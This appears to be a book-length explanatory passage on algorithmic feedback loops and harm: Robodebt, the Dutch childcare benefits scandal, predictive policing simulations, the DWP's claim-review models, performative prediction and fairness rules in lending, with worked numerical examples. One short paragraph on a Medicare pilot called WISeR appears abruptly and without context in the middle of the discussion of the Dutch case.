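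A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the legislation. Lawyers for the victims used the commission's evidence to reopen the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to court approval. Shared equally among 433,000 people, this would be about A$1,100 each.

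### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays working parents a childcare benefit in advance and settles the exact amount later. During the 2010s, it could take back a full year's benefit over a small fault, such as a missing signature or a parent's failure to show that they had paid all of their own contribution. Many parents received demands for tens of thousands of euros.

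From 2013 the authority also used a risk classification model to choose which applications its staff should check. The model was trained on past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, which raises the separate problem of fraud models that learn from their own investigations. *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), an Amnesty International report, explains that the model gave applicants without Dutch nationality higher risk scores. Staff who reviewed an application could not see why its score was high. The Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

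Some families came under suspicion without the model. In 2014 a fraud team investigated a childminding agency in Eindhoven, then treated its customers as suspects and stopped the benefits of more than 200 families. Many of the parents had a migrant background. The National Ombudsman criticised the team's methods in 2017, but the families waited years for their money.

The rule on full repayment cost poorer parents the most, even when officials applied it to everyone. The benefit covers a larger share of the bill for people on low incomes, so they had more to pay back. For example, two hypothetical families might each spend €14,400 a year on childcare and each lack proof of a single €100 payment. If the benefit covers €4,800 for one family and €13,200 for the poorer one, each has to repay that full amount.

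### How the debts compounded

Suppose the second family is a single mother, Lotte, who earns €1,900 a month after tax. Her childcare costs €1,200 a month, and the benefit pays €1,100 of it. The authority stops her benefit and demands the €13,200 within two years, which is €550 a month. If she can't afford childcare, she has to give up work and live on, say, €1,100 a month in social assistance.

| Per month | Before | After, if she keeps her job | After, if she gives it up |
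|---|---|---|---|
| Wage or social assistance | €1,900 | €1,900 | €1,100 |
| Childcare benefit | €1,100 | €0 | €0 |
| Childcare bill | −€1,200 | −€1,200 | €0 |
| Repayment | €0 | −€550 | −€550 |
| Left for everything else | €1,800 | €150 | €550 |

Giving up her job leaves Lotte €400 a month better off than keeping it. She still loses €1,250 a month compared with before, or €30,000 over the two years, because of one missing receipt for €100. The example leaves out rent arrears, interest on loans and the wages she may lose later because of the career gap. It also assumes a single year's debt, but many parents received demands for several years at once.

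The authority's collection methods added to the harm. It could withhold other benefits, such as help with rent, to pay off the debt. If officials decided that a parent had acted with intent or gross negligence, they refused the usual payment plan, which would have limited repayments to what the family could afford. As a result, the parents with the largest debts often had the least time to repay them. Parents who fell behind were also charged collection costs.

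Some families also lost custody of their children, and well over a thousand children of affected parents spent time in care. In 2022, Statistics Netherlands compared affected families with similar ones and found that becoming a victim of the scandal had not made child-protection measures more likely. The affected families had more problems to begin with. The comparison estimates an average effect, so it can't rule out that debt pushed some families into crisis.

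The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. It promised each recognised victim at least €30,000, which would only just cover Lotte's losses over two years. It also cancelled or took over many of the victims' debts and later added payments for their children. By 2025 nearly 70,000 people had applied, and the government had recognised around 40,000 as victims. Parents who had lost more than €30,000 could ask for a fuller assessment, but many waited years for one.

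### Was unlawful policy the real cause?

A simpler explanation for both scandals is that governments broke the law or wrote harsh rules, and the software carried them out. For Robodebt, this explains most of the harm. The law required officials to use a person's income in each fortnight. If the government had obeyed it, Mia would have owed nothing, however badly ministers wanted savings. The scheme did not use a forecasting model, so a better one would not have helped.

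The government went ahead with averaging after its own lawyers had warned against it. Ministers had promised the budget more than A$1 billion in savings from the programme, and stopping to check its legality would have put those savings at risk. The calculation left out the people who stood to lose from the error. The law limited what officials could do, but the savings target gave them a reason not to look at that limit too closely. Several officials knew about the legal problem, so it would be too generous to call this a mistake in the design of an objective.

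The explanation fits the Dutch case less well. Using nationality in the risk model was unlawful, but the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court for such cases, upheld the rule on full repayment for years. Following the law as the courts then understood it would therefore not have protected Lotte. Only in October 2019 did the Council rule that the authority could reduce the benefit in proportion to the fault. A parliamentary committee reported in *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020) that the authority, lawmakers and judges had all violated basic principles of the rule of law.

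A proportional rule would have cut her benefit by about €92, the share that corresponds to the missing €100, and her job would have been safe even with the same risk model. Changing only the model would have done much less, because the repayment rule set the size of the debts and the model helped determine who received them. A model that treated nationalities equally, which is part of what Amsterdam later attempted in a welfare pilot, would have spread the ruinous debts across different families without making them smaller. A more accurate model might even have increased the harm by finding more parents with trivial errors.

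But the repayment rule itself gave almost no weight to the harm of charging people wrongly or too much. If officials had considered that harm, they would have had a reason to ask Lotte for the receipt before demanding €13,200. The objective and the policy are hard to separate here because the same indifference to the parents' losses shaped both.

WISeR didn't change the coverage rules, and the GAO's objection concerns the procedure for creating the pilot. If audits show that the companies refused many valid requests, each of those refusals will have broken Medicare's rules, but the contract that rewarded them could still be legal. CMS could test whether the payment terms lead to more wrongful refusals by paying some companies a flat fee to review the same kinds of request and comparing how many valid ones each group refuses.

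## When past decisions decide what data the system sees

The Dutch tax authority trained its risk model on applications that officials had already judged. Researchers call this problem selective labels, because an institution learns the outcome only for the cases it selected. A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, and an inspector finds fraud only in the claims she opens. Even when every record is accurate, the missing cases may differ from the recorded ones in ways nobody can see. This is a separate problem from label bias, in which the records misstate the outcome.

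### Mistakes that never come to light

The lender in the earlier example, who earns €200 on a repaid loan and loses €800 on a default, refuses anyone whose chance of repaying is below 80%. If its model puts a group's chance at 90% when it is really 70%, the lender makes the loans, sees the defaults and corrects the model. If the model puts it at 70% when it is really 90%, the lender refuses the whole group and never sees the repayments that would prove the model wrong. The lender gives up an average of €100 per person (0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 800), and the group goes without credit. It could lend to 50 of them as a test, but its own forecast is that the test would lose €5,000, so a lender that looks only at this year's profit won't try it, and the error can last indefinitely.

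An agency that wants to find as many errors as possible has a similar problem. Suppose 10% of benefit claims are wrong in each of two towns. Inspectors check 300 claims in the first town and find 30 errors, then check 100 in the second and find 10. If the agency allocates next year's inspections in proportion to the errors on record, the first town will again get three times as many.

Dividing the errors found by the number of inspections would show that the towns have the same error rate. But this can also fail if one town has had very few inspections. If one inspection in ten finds an error on average, ten inspections have a 35% chance of finding none (0.9¹⁰), and an agency that goes only where its success rate is highest would never return to find the errors it missed.

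### Drawing balls from an urn

Predictive policing software uses crime records to decide where officers should patrol. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model it with one officer, two districts (here North and South) and an urn that holds one ball for each recorded crime, red for North and black for South. Each day goes as follows:

1. The department draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the district of that colour and puts the ball back.
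2. The officer discovers a crime there with probability λ_N in North or λ_S in South.
3. If the officer discovers one, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

If the urn holds n_N red balls and n_S black ones, the chance that a day adds a red ball is

P(new red ball) = n_N ÷ (n_N + n_S) × λ_N

The first part is the chance that the officer goes to North, and the second is the crime rate there. The records therefore combine how much crime a district has with how often the police look for it.

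Suppose the two districts have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. Here is one possible sequence, leaving out the days when the officer finds nothing.

| Crime found | District | Red balls (North) | Black balls (South) | Chance that the next crime found is in North |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1st | North | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 2nd | North | 3 | 1 | 75% |
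| 3rd | South | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| 4th | North | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| 5th | North | 5 | 2 | 71% |

The early lead came from chance, but it affects every later draw. In this model, the first five crimes all come from the same district one time in three. If the officer chose the district by tossing a coin each morning, that would happen only one time in sixteen.

In the long run, North's share of the balls settles at a random value drawn from a Beta(n_N, n_S) distribution, where n_N and n_S are the starting numbers. With one ball each at the start, every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. A longer history, with starting numbers of 609 and 379, makes the result more predictable, but the share stays close to 62% when the correct answer is still 50%.

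### When one district has slightly more crime

Ensign and colleagues prove that if the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to North and 11% of visits to South, South's share of the records tends to 100%, whatever the starting numbers. The records behave like two savings accounts that pay 10% and 11% interest. The second account eventually holds nearly all the money, but this can take a very long time. If the districts start with equal numbers of records, and you ignore chance, South's records have to grow about 2,000-fold before there are twice as many as North's.

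The shift is much faster in a variant of the model where the department discards old records and divides its 1,000 monthly patrols according to the previous month's discoveries.

| Month | Patrols in North | Patrols in South | Crimes found in North | Crimes found in South | South's share of next month's patrols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 | 52.4% |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 | 54.8% |
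| 3 | 452 | 548 | 45 | 60 | 57.1% |
| 4 | 429 | 571 | 43 | 63 | 59.4% |
| 12 | 260 | 740 | 26 | 81 | 75.8% |
| 24 | 100 | 900 | 10 | 99 | 90.8% |

South has 52.4% of the crime (11 ÷ 21). The department reaches exactly that share after one month and then overshoots, because it treats the effect of its own extra patrols as further evidence of crime.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on the objective. Ensign and colleagues assume that a district's share of the police should match its share of the crime. If a department instead wants to discover as many crimes as possible, its results have improved, from 105 a month to 109, and it would reach 110 by sending no patrols to North. The increase so far is less than 5%, but people in South now live with nine times as many patrols as people in North. If the crime rates are equal, every split finds the same number of crimes, so a department with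 this objective has no reason to correct even a very lopsided one.

The calculation assumes that the 900th patrol in a district finds as much as the first. In practice, each extra patrol probably finds less than the one before, which would make concentrating patrols less rewarding.

### Stopping the runaway

Ensign and colleagues correct the model by adding a second draw. After the officer discovers a crime, the department draws another ball and records the crime only if the ball has the other district's colour. Writing n for the total number of balls, the chances become

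P(new red ball) = (n_N ÷ n) × λ_N × (n_S ÷ n)

P(new black ball) = (n_S ÷ n) × λ_S × (n_N ÷ n)

The two expressions now differ only in the crime rates, so new records build up in the ratio λ_N to λ_S. In month 24 above, the department would discard 10% of North's 10 discoveries and 90% of South's 99. That leaves 9 and 9.9, which are in the correct ratio of 10 to 11.

Discarding records wastes data. A department could instead keep them all and give each one less weight the more often officers visit the district it came from. Survey statisticians have long used this method, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, when some people are more likely than others to be sampled. It fails if officers never visit a district, because there are no records to reweight. It also requires officers to discover crime at a rate that matches the true rate. If they stop more people per hour in South because they expect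 more crime there, the corrected records will still be wrong.

Residents' reports reduce the problem but don't remove it, because people can call the police whether or not an officer is nearby, but some call less than others. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, describe a simulation of Bogotá that used only victims' reports. It predicted fewer hotspots in districts where people report less, regardless of how much crime those districts had.

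### Simulations of Oakland and Baltimore

The best-known evidence comes from Kristian Lum and William Isaac, who in 2016 simulated how PredPol, a commercial program, would direct drug policing in Oakland. PredPol's method comes from models of earthquake aftershocks. It estimates the crime rate in an area at time t as

λ(t) = μ + Σᵢ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

where μ is the area's background rate and each earlier crime, at time tᵢ, temporarily raises the estimate. θ sets the size of this effect and ω how quickly it fades. The formula uses no data on race or income. Lum and Isaac compared its predictions with the likely locations of drug users, which they estimated from public health surveys. The program repeatedly sent police back to the same neighbourhoods, mainly poor and minority ones, and its predictions moved away from the estimated pattern of drug use.

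Ensign and colleagues put the same data into their urn model. The area with the most police records had 609 drug incidents and a randomly chosen area had 7, a ratio of 87 to 1, while estimated drug use differed by only 1.6 to 1. Much of the imbalance therefore existed before any software was used. Some of it may have a reasonable explanation, since drug use at home is less visible to police, and perhaps less of a concern to neighbours, than dealing in the street.

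In the simulation, each record had a 1% chance of disappearing every day. Within 1,000 days, the department was sending its officer only to the busiest area, although estimated drug use would have justified sending 61% of patrols there. The error was much smaller when residents' reports counted as much as officers' discoveries. The model's formula then gives that area about 66% of patrols, but this assumes that residents report drug use at its true rate, which seems optimistic.

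They also ran 300 one-year simulations of PredPol itself. Its patrol shares fluctuated wildly from run to run and did not approach the correct split, though they did not settle on one area as neatly as the urn's. When the researchers filtered the discoveries as they had for the urn, the shares moved around the correct value, but were still very noisy.

Neither study tested whether PredPol was worse than what police would otherwise do. Semsar and colleagues did, using Baltimore crime records to compare it with hot spots policing, an older method that sends officers wherever recorded crime has been densest. One version of hot spots policing used the previous month's records, and another used a longer history, as PredPol does. The simulation covered 300 days in eight settings, which varied the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents' reports counted.

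PredPol covered the largest share of crimes on average in seven of the eight settings. In five of them it also had the smallest gap between the average police shares of Black and White neighbourhoods. But with PredPol, police became more unevenly spread between neighbourhoods over time in all eight settings. The same happened in six settings with hot spots policing based on one month of records, and in three with the version that used a longer history. By the last day, the longer-history version was the most accurate in six settings. A short trial could therefore favour a program that does worse over several years.

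The direction of the bias depended on which crime records PredPol used. With only aggravated assaults, police shifted towards Black neighbourhoods. With all crimes, they shifted towards White neighbourhoods in most settings, although Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most simulations.

The simulation treats Baltimore's crime records as a complete list of the crimes that happened, which limits what its results can show about race. If police had recorded a larger share of the crime in Black neighbourhoods, the extra records would count as extra crime, and extra patrols there would look proportionate. The simulation also leaves out any effect of patrols on crime, so it cannot show whether sending officers back to a neighbourhood makes it safer.

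### What researchers have observed in real policing

In 2018, Brantingham, Mohler and colleagues reported the main field experiment, a randomised trial of the same kind of forecasting model in Los Angeles. The algorithm chose 20 hotspots for patrols on some days, and human analysts chose them on others. According to Semsar and colleagues, the researchers found no significant racial differences in arrests between the two kinds of day.

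This is evidence against the claim that switching from analysts to the algorithm immediately makes arrests more biased. It doesn't show that either method was unbiased, since both could have skewed arrests in the same way. The trial also did not measure where police became concentrated after long use. Its design would make a feedback loop hard to detect, because arrests from the algorithm's days could have entered the records that analysts used on other days, so the loop would affect both sides of the comparison.

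Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, cites a 2021 investigation of PredPol, software used to direct police, which found that its predictions disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods and largely avoided White ones. These were real predictions, but the pattern could reflect the original records, residents' reports, actual crime, a feedback loop or some mixture of these. So far, runaway feedback has appeared in models and simulations, and the field evidence doesn't establish whether it happens in real police departments.

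### Which part of the system each loop alters

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 27 papers and sorts feedback loops by which part of the system a decision alters.

| Loop | What the decision alters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes forward | Non-native speakers stop using a voice assistant that misunderstands them |
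| Individual | What a person is actually like | News recommendations change a reader's political opinions |
| Feature | The data on record about a person | A borrower repays a loan, and her credit score rises |
| Outcome | The result that the model predicts | A higher interest rate makes a borrower less likely to repay |
| Model | The examples used for training | Patrols determine which crimes enter the records |

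The right remedy depends on the type of loop. Reweighting the records can repair the model loop in predictive policing, but it cannot bring back people who have stopped applying for a job or using a product. One system can contain several loops, and Pagan and colleagues note that a loop can also reduce a bias. For example, a lender who sees defaults can correct an overoptimistic model.

The five categories cover the papers in the review, but not every feedback loop that occurs in practice. In South Africa, refusals of the Social Relief of Distress grant led the Treasury to cut the grant's budget. This loop changed how many people the system could help, an effect the table does not include.

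### Choosing Universal Credit claims for review

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a system that could develop a model loop. Universal Credit is the country's main benefit for working-age people who are out of work or on low incomes. In the test, an AI model picks claims for review and staff make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (19 November 2026).

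A month earlier, the MP Ben Spencer had asked how many claims such models had referred for investigation since 2023, what proportion investigators upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic, such as age or race. The department answered on 22 October, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and it gave no rates. This is consistent with the November report because a review is not a fraud investigation, though a review can still end in a demand for repayment.

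The department began these reviews, which it calls Targeted Case Reviews, in 2022. Before the test, it used automation and data matching to pick cases, according to *DWP's Targeted Case Review*, a guide from the anti-poverty charity CPAG. A review can find that someone receives too much or too little, but the department judges the programme mainly by estimated savings from overpayments found and future overpayments prevented. If a model were built to maximise those savings, finding people who receive too little would not count towards its objective.

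*Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (National Audit Office, 2025) reports that staff had reviewed 1.15 million claims by March 2025 and saved an estimated £581 million. The department expects to save £13.6 billion by March 2030, so the pressure to find errors will grow. In 2024–25, 20% of the reviewed claims were incorrect, compared with 24% in a random sample that the department checks for its annual statistics. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the random check counts any error above 10p, while the reviews look for larger ones. A better-targeted model could save money and spare many people with correct claims from a review.

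Being reviewed can be a serious burden. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a 64-year-old woman in Bristol whose claim the department has reviewed repeatedly since August 2024, although her doctor warned that she was a suicide risk. The department is supposed to leave at least six months between reviews, but it twice started a new one sooner. There is no evidence that the AI model picked her, but her first review ended with a demand for nearly £2,000. If the department trains a model on past reviews, cases like hers will count as successes, which could make the model more likely to select similar people for review.

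### How to tell whether a loop is forming

The results of the selected reviews are not enough, because they exclude the claims that nobody checked. The department also needs to review some claims at random, whatever their score, and compare the results by group each time it updates the model. In this invented example, half of all claimants are under 35.

| Year | Under-35s' share of selected reviews | Errors in the random sample if a loop is forming (under 35 / 35 and over) | Errors in the random sample if behaviour is changing (under 35 / 35 and over) |
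|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% / 20% | 20% / 20% |
| 2 | 60% | 20% / 20% | 24% / 16% |
| 3 | 70% | 20% / 20% | 28% / 12% |

In both cases, the selected reviews would find a growing share of errors among under-35s, so only the random sample can distinguish the two. About 1,700 random reviews in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 20% and 24%. That is few for a programme that has checked more than a million claims, but each random review still burdens someone the department has no particular reason to suspect.

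The department already does part of this with an older model, which flags suspicious requests for advance payments of Universal Credit. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) explains that staff receive a mix of flagged requests and a random control group, without knowing which are which. Staff who know that a computer has flagged a case may search it harder and so find more. *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, by the campaign group Foxglove, describes a similar arrangement. The group had set out to challenge a benefit fraud algorithm as unfair to disabled people, but concluded that the risk scores did not appear to influence caseworkers' decisions.

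The control group showed that the advances model was about three times as good at finding fraud as random selection. The published comparison between demographic groups is less informative because it covers only flagged requests. The model flagged people aged 45 and over more often than those aged 35 to 44, but staff were less likely to reject the older group's flagged requests, which suggests that the model flags too many older people. It also flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, and staff rejected flagged requests from both groups at about the same rate.

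The National Audit Office counts this second result as over-referral too, but it is ambiguous. If the model flags 100 out of 1,000 foreign applicants and 50 out of 1,000 British ones, and staff reject 30% of those flagged in each group, they find 30 suspect requests from foreign applicants and 15 from British ones. The difference may be real, or the model may be missing British cases that nobody checked. Control group results, broken down by nationality, could help show which is true.

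The department plans to retrain the advances model to reduce these disparities. If it trains the new version only on flagged requests, that version could miss the same kinds of cases as the old one. For the Universal Credit reviews, the department could start with the random sample behind its annual statistics, if it applied the same definition of an error to both sets of claims and had enough data on each group. Even a full answer to Spencer's question would not have provided this evidence, because Spencer asked only about claims that a model had referred.

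## When decisions change the people they judge

Random checks can fill gaps in records that cover only the cases an institution selected. They help less when the decision changes the person. A loan can pay for a course that leads to a better job, or it can become a debt that ruins the borrower's credit. Either way, if the borrower applies again next year, the risk of lending to them will have changed, partly because of the lender's first decision.

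### Forecasts that alter what they forecast

In performative prediction, acting on a forecast changes the outcome. This can help bring about the predicted outcome, as with the higher interest rate mentioned earlier, or help prevent it, as when a doctor predicts an illness in time to treat it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) covers both kinds, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that changing the outcome is sometimes the whole purpose of the prediction.

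Ordinary machine learning looks for the model that makes the smallest errors on a fixed population. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, replace the fixed population with D(θ), the population that results from using a model with settings θ. The model's performative risk is its average error on that population:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Z is a person's data and outcome, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. The model's settings, θ, appear twice because they change both its predictions and the people it makes predictions about.

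When a model's forecasts become less accurate, the usual response is to retrain it on new data. If repeated retraining stops changing the model, it is performatively stable, meaning it is the best fit to the population it has helped to create. A different model might still have a lower performative risk, and the model with the lowest performative risk is called performatively optimal.

An example adapted from the paper's biased coin shows why the difference matters for disadvantaged groups. A lender has two equally large groups of borrowers. If it treated everyone alike, 70% of one group and 30% of the other would repay. But the lender sets interest rates based on its forecasts, and for each percentage point a forecast is above or below 50%, the true repayment rate rises or falls by a quarter of a point.

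| Model | Forecast for the two groups | Actual repayment | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original data | 70% and 30% | 75% and 25% | 0.190 |
| Stable after retraining | 77% and 23% | 77% and 23% | 0.179 |
| Lowest performative risk | 90% and 10% | 80% and 20% | 0.170 |

The optimal model's forecasts are too extreme. It predicts 10% repayment for a group in which 20% repay, but it has the smallest average error because it pushes both groups towards outcomes that are easier to predict. The gap between the groups is now 60 points instead of 40. A lender that fully understood its own influence and aimed for accuracy would therefore harm the second group more than one that simply kept retraining.

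Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if small changes to the model have only small effects on the population and the penalty for errors is suitably curved. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal models are also close together. Without such conditions, retraining may never converge. Retraining can also converge to the worst model, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which it reaches the one with the highest performative risk.

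### What a loan does to the borrower

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, study how lending changes a group's average credit score. If ρ is an applicant's chance of repaying, a loan has two expected effects:

lender's profit = u₊ρ + u₋(1 − ρ)

change in the borrower's score = c₊ρ + c₋(1 − ρ)

Here u₊ and c₊ are the lender's and the borrower's gains from a repayment, and u₋ and c₋, which are negative, are their losses from a default. In the paper's simulations, a repayment raises the borrower's score by 75 points and a default lowers it by 150. The expected change in score is positive when 75ρ > 150(1 − ρ), or when ρ is above 0.67.

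A lender that gains 1 on repayment and loses 4 on default, the same proportions as the €200 and €800 in the earlier examples, lends when the probability of repayment is above 0.8. If it loses only 1 on default, the threshold falls to 0.5.

| Chance of repayment | Expected change in score | Profit if a default costs 4 | Profit if a default costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +52.5 | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| 75% | +18.75 | −0.25 | +0.5 |
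| 60% | −15 | −1.0 | +0.2 |
| 40% | −60 | −2.0 | −0.2 |

Both lenders know every applicant's exact chance of repaying. The first refuses everyone whose chance is between 67% and 80%, although a loan would help them on average. The second lends to everyone between 50% and 67%, even though the loan would on average hurt them.

A lender can move from the first position to the second even if its customers stay the same. If it can recover €600 of the €800 by seizing the borrower's car, a default costs it only €200, and its threshold falls from 80% to 50%. A borrower who defaults then loses the car as well as the 150 points.

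### When the pursuit of profit does no active harm

Liu and colleagues say that a lending policy does active harm to a group if it lowers the group's average score. Their main assumption is that every loan with a positive expected profit also raises the borrower's expected score. In the formulas above, this means

u₋ ÷ u₊ < c₋ ÷ c₊

For the first lender, −4 is less than −2, so the assumption holds. A lender that only maximises profit then does no active harm, because every loan it makes has a positive expected effect on the borrower. Some borrowers will still default and end up worse off, but the group's expected average can't fall.

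The assumption fails for the lender that can seize the car, because −1 is greater than −2. It can also fail for the first lender if the credit score understates the harm of a default. Suppose a default leads to an eviction and does as much harm in total as losing 400 points. The borrower would then need a repayment chance above 84% to benefit, but the lender would still lend to anyone with a chance of at least 80%. The result also depends on accurate forecasts, since a lender that overestimates people's chances of repaying will make loans that hurt them.

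Even where the assumption holds, a group can fall further behind without suffering active harm. In the model, a refusal does not change a person's score, so people who get few loans stay where they are while others move up.

### How a fairness rule can lower scores

Regulators or the lender might respond by requiring equal treatment of two groups. Liu and colleagues examine two common rules. Demographic parity requires the lender to approve the same share of each group. Equal opportunity requires it to approve the same share of the people in each group who would repay.

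In a hypothetical example, a disadvantaged group has 100 people, of whom 20 have a 90% chance of repaying a loan, 30 have a 75% chance and 50 have a 40% chance. The advantaged group has 1,000 people, 800 with a 90% chance and 200 with a 75% chance. The lender loses 4 on each default and makes as much profit as each rule allows.

| Rule | Loans to the disadvantaged group | Average change in that group's score | Profit the lender gives up |
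|---|---|---|---|
| Highest profit | 20 | +10.5 | 0 |
| Demographic parity | 80 | −1.9 | 67.5 |
| Equal opportunity | about 74 | +1.8 | about 55 |
| Best for the group's score | 50 | +16.1 | 7.5 |

With no fairness rule, the lender approves 80% of the advantaged group and 20% of the disadvantaged one. The advantaged group's average score rises by 42 points, and the gap between the groups widens by more than 30 points, even though neither group's average falls.

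Demographic parity makes this worse. The lender could comply by refusing hundreds of safe borrowers in the large group, but approving 60 more people in the small one is cheaper. Half of those 60 have only a 40% chance of repaying, and their defaults outweigh everyone else's gains. Equal opportunity produces slightly fewer of these loans and avoids active harm, but the group still does worse than under plain profit maximisation.

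The outcome depends heavily on the size of the groups. If the disadvantaged group also had 1,000 people, with its proportions of safe and risky borrowers unchanged, risky loans to that group would cost the lender more than turning away safe borrowers in the other group. Under demographic parity, the lender would approve 50% of each group, which is the best rate for the disadvantaged group.

Liu and colleagues also show that equal opportunity can reduce lending to a disadvantaged group. This happens if most of the group's likely repayers are very safe borrowers whom the lender already approves, so that it approves a larger share of repayers there than in the advantaged group. But they find that both fairness rules are more likely to help if the lender underestimates how many people in the disadvantaged group would repay, as a lender with biased labels might.

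They also ran simulations with a US sample of 301,536 credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the lender 4 times what a repayment earned, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers, while equal opportunity did not lower it and had about the same effect as maximising profit. When a default cost 10 times as much as a repayment earned, the profit-maximising threshold for lending rose to a 91% chance of repayment, and neither fairness rule increased lending enough to lower scores.

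They suggest instead maximising the disadvantaged group's expected improvement directly, while limiting how much profit the lender gives up. The last row of the table shows the result in the example, which costs the lender far less than either fairness rule. But this approach requires a good forecast of how a loan will affect each borrower, and few lenders have had a reason to make one.

### When a fairer policy also serves the lender better

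The figures for lost profit cover only the first round of loans. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, a paper from November 2026, ask what happens when the borrowers come back. Their lender chooses a policy by minimising

(1 − λ) × lender's loss + λ × unfairness

on data from before any loans. The fairness weight λ runs from 0, where only the lender's loss counts, to 1, where only fairness does. On those data a fairer policy always costs the lender something, or at best nothing. After the loans have changed people's scores, however, a policy with a higher weight can be better on one count and no worse on the other.

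An applicant with a 79% chance of repaying would fall just below the first lender's threshold of 80%. Lending to her would bring an expected loss of only 0.05. If repaying raised her chance next time to 88%, her second loan would be worth 0.40 to the lender. If she defaulted, the lender would refuse her next time and lose nothing more. The expected profit on the second loan is therefore 0.79 × 0.40, or about 0.32. If the lender refused her at the start, she would stay at 79% and it would refuse her again.

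Valdrighi and colleagues generalise this. Suppose that accepting disadvantaged applicants at the lender's break-even point leaves them, on average, less costly to the lender than refusing them would. Then giving fairness no weight, or very little, is never the best choice, because some policy that gives it more weight is at least as good for the lender after deployment, at least as fair, and better on one of the two.

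This holds for what they call Rawlsian fairness, which aims to reduce the burden on the worse-off group and never lowers either group's approval rate. Egalitarian fairness aims to make the two groups' burdens equal, which can mean refusing more people in the advantaged group. The lender must then gain more on the disadvantaged group than it loses on the advantaged one, and the policy must not leave the advantaged group worse off than the other.

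They tested this with the 2003 credit scores and a simulated pool of 500,000 applicants. The lender gained 1 on repayment and lost 5 on default, so it broke even at an 83% chance of repayment. A default lowered the borrower's score by 150 points, and this time a refusal lowered the applicant's score by 50.

| Points gained on repayment | A loan raises the expected score above | Smallest fairness weight worth using | Score threshold for Black applicants at that weight |
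|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 80% | 0.09 | about 620 |
| 75 | 67% | 0.19 | about 580 |
| 150 | 50% | 0.27 | about 550 |

With no weight on fairness, the threshold for Black applicants was about 655. The threshold for White applicants did not change in any of these three cases. The more a repayment improves someone's prospects, the further the lender should lower its threshold for Black applicants, even if it cares only about its own later results. Under egalitarian fairness, the lender's later results were instead best with no weight on fairness, because a weight near 0.4 led it to raise the threshold for White applicants, who were 88% of the population, from about 600 to 700.

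This comparison makes fairness look somewhat better for the lender than it is, because it counts only the lender's results after people's scores have changed and omits the cost of the first loans. That cost is tiny for someone at 79% but grows as the threshold falls, so a lender that added up both rounds might prefer a smaller weight. Separate thresholds for Black and White applicants may also be illegal in lending.

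### Accuracy gained at the applicants' expense

So far the lender's losses have been financial, and refusing an applicant has cost it nothing. Many institutions instead judge a system by its accuracy, which also counts refusing someone who would have repaid as an error. Valdrighi and colleagues show that accuracy can improve because applicants have become less likely to repay.

Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, and 100 applicants each have a 49% chance. It refuses them all, although about 49 would have repaid. If it lowers its threshold to 49% and approves them, about 51 default, and their chance of repaying next time drops to 20%. The other 49 repay, but in this example repaying doesn't improve their chance of repaying next time.

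| Second round | Threshold of 50% | Threshold of 49% |
|---|---|---|
| People approved | 0 | 49 |
| Approved people who default | 0 | 25 |
| Refused people who would have repaid | 49 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 51% | 65% |
| Average chance of repaying | 49% | 34% |

Accuracy rises by 14 points because half the applicants are now such poor risks that refusing them is usually correct. The lower threshold also looks fairer, since the lender approves more people. But the lender's profits do not improve, because it loses slightly more on the 49 approved applicants than it earns from them.

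The paper's own simulation used the same extreme assumption, that scores can fall after a default but never rise. As the fairness weight increased, more Black applicants got loans, their average chance of repaying fell, and the lender's measured accuracy improved, although its profit never did.

A fairness measure can also improve when a decision harms someone. If the measure counts only refused people who would have repaid, a refusal that ruins someone's finances can improve it, because that person can no longer repay and so no longer counts as wrongly refused. An auditor who checked accuracy and this measure would see both improve.

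### Investing less when the reward is unlikely

People also respond to decisions they expect. Liu, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally*, model people who decide whether to pay for training before they apply for a job. If the job is worth w to them and the training costs C, they train only if

w × (TPR − FPR) > C

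The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of a group's trained members whom the employer accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of its untrained members whom the employer accepts. A low TPR discourages training because the effort may go unrewarded, and a high FPR discourages it because people may get the job without training.

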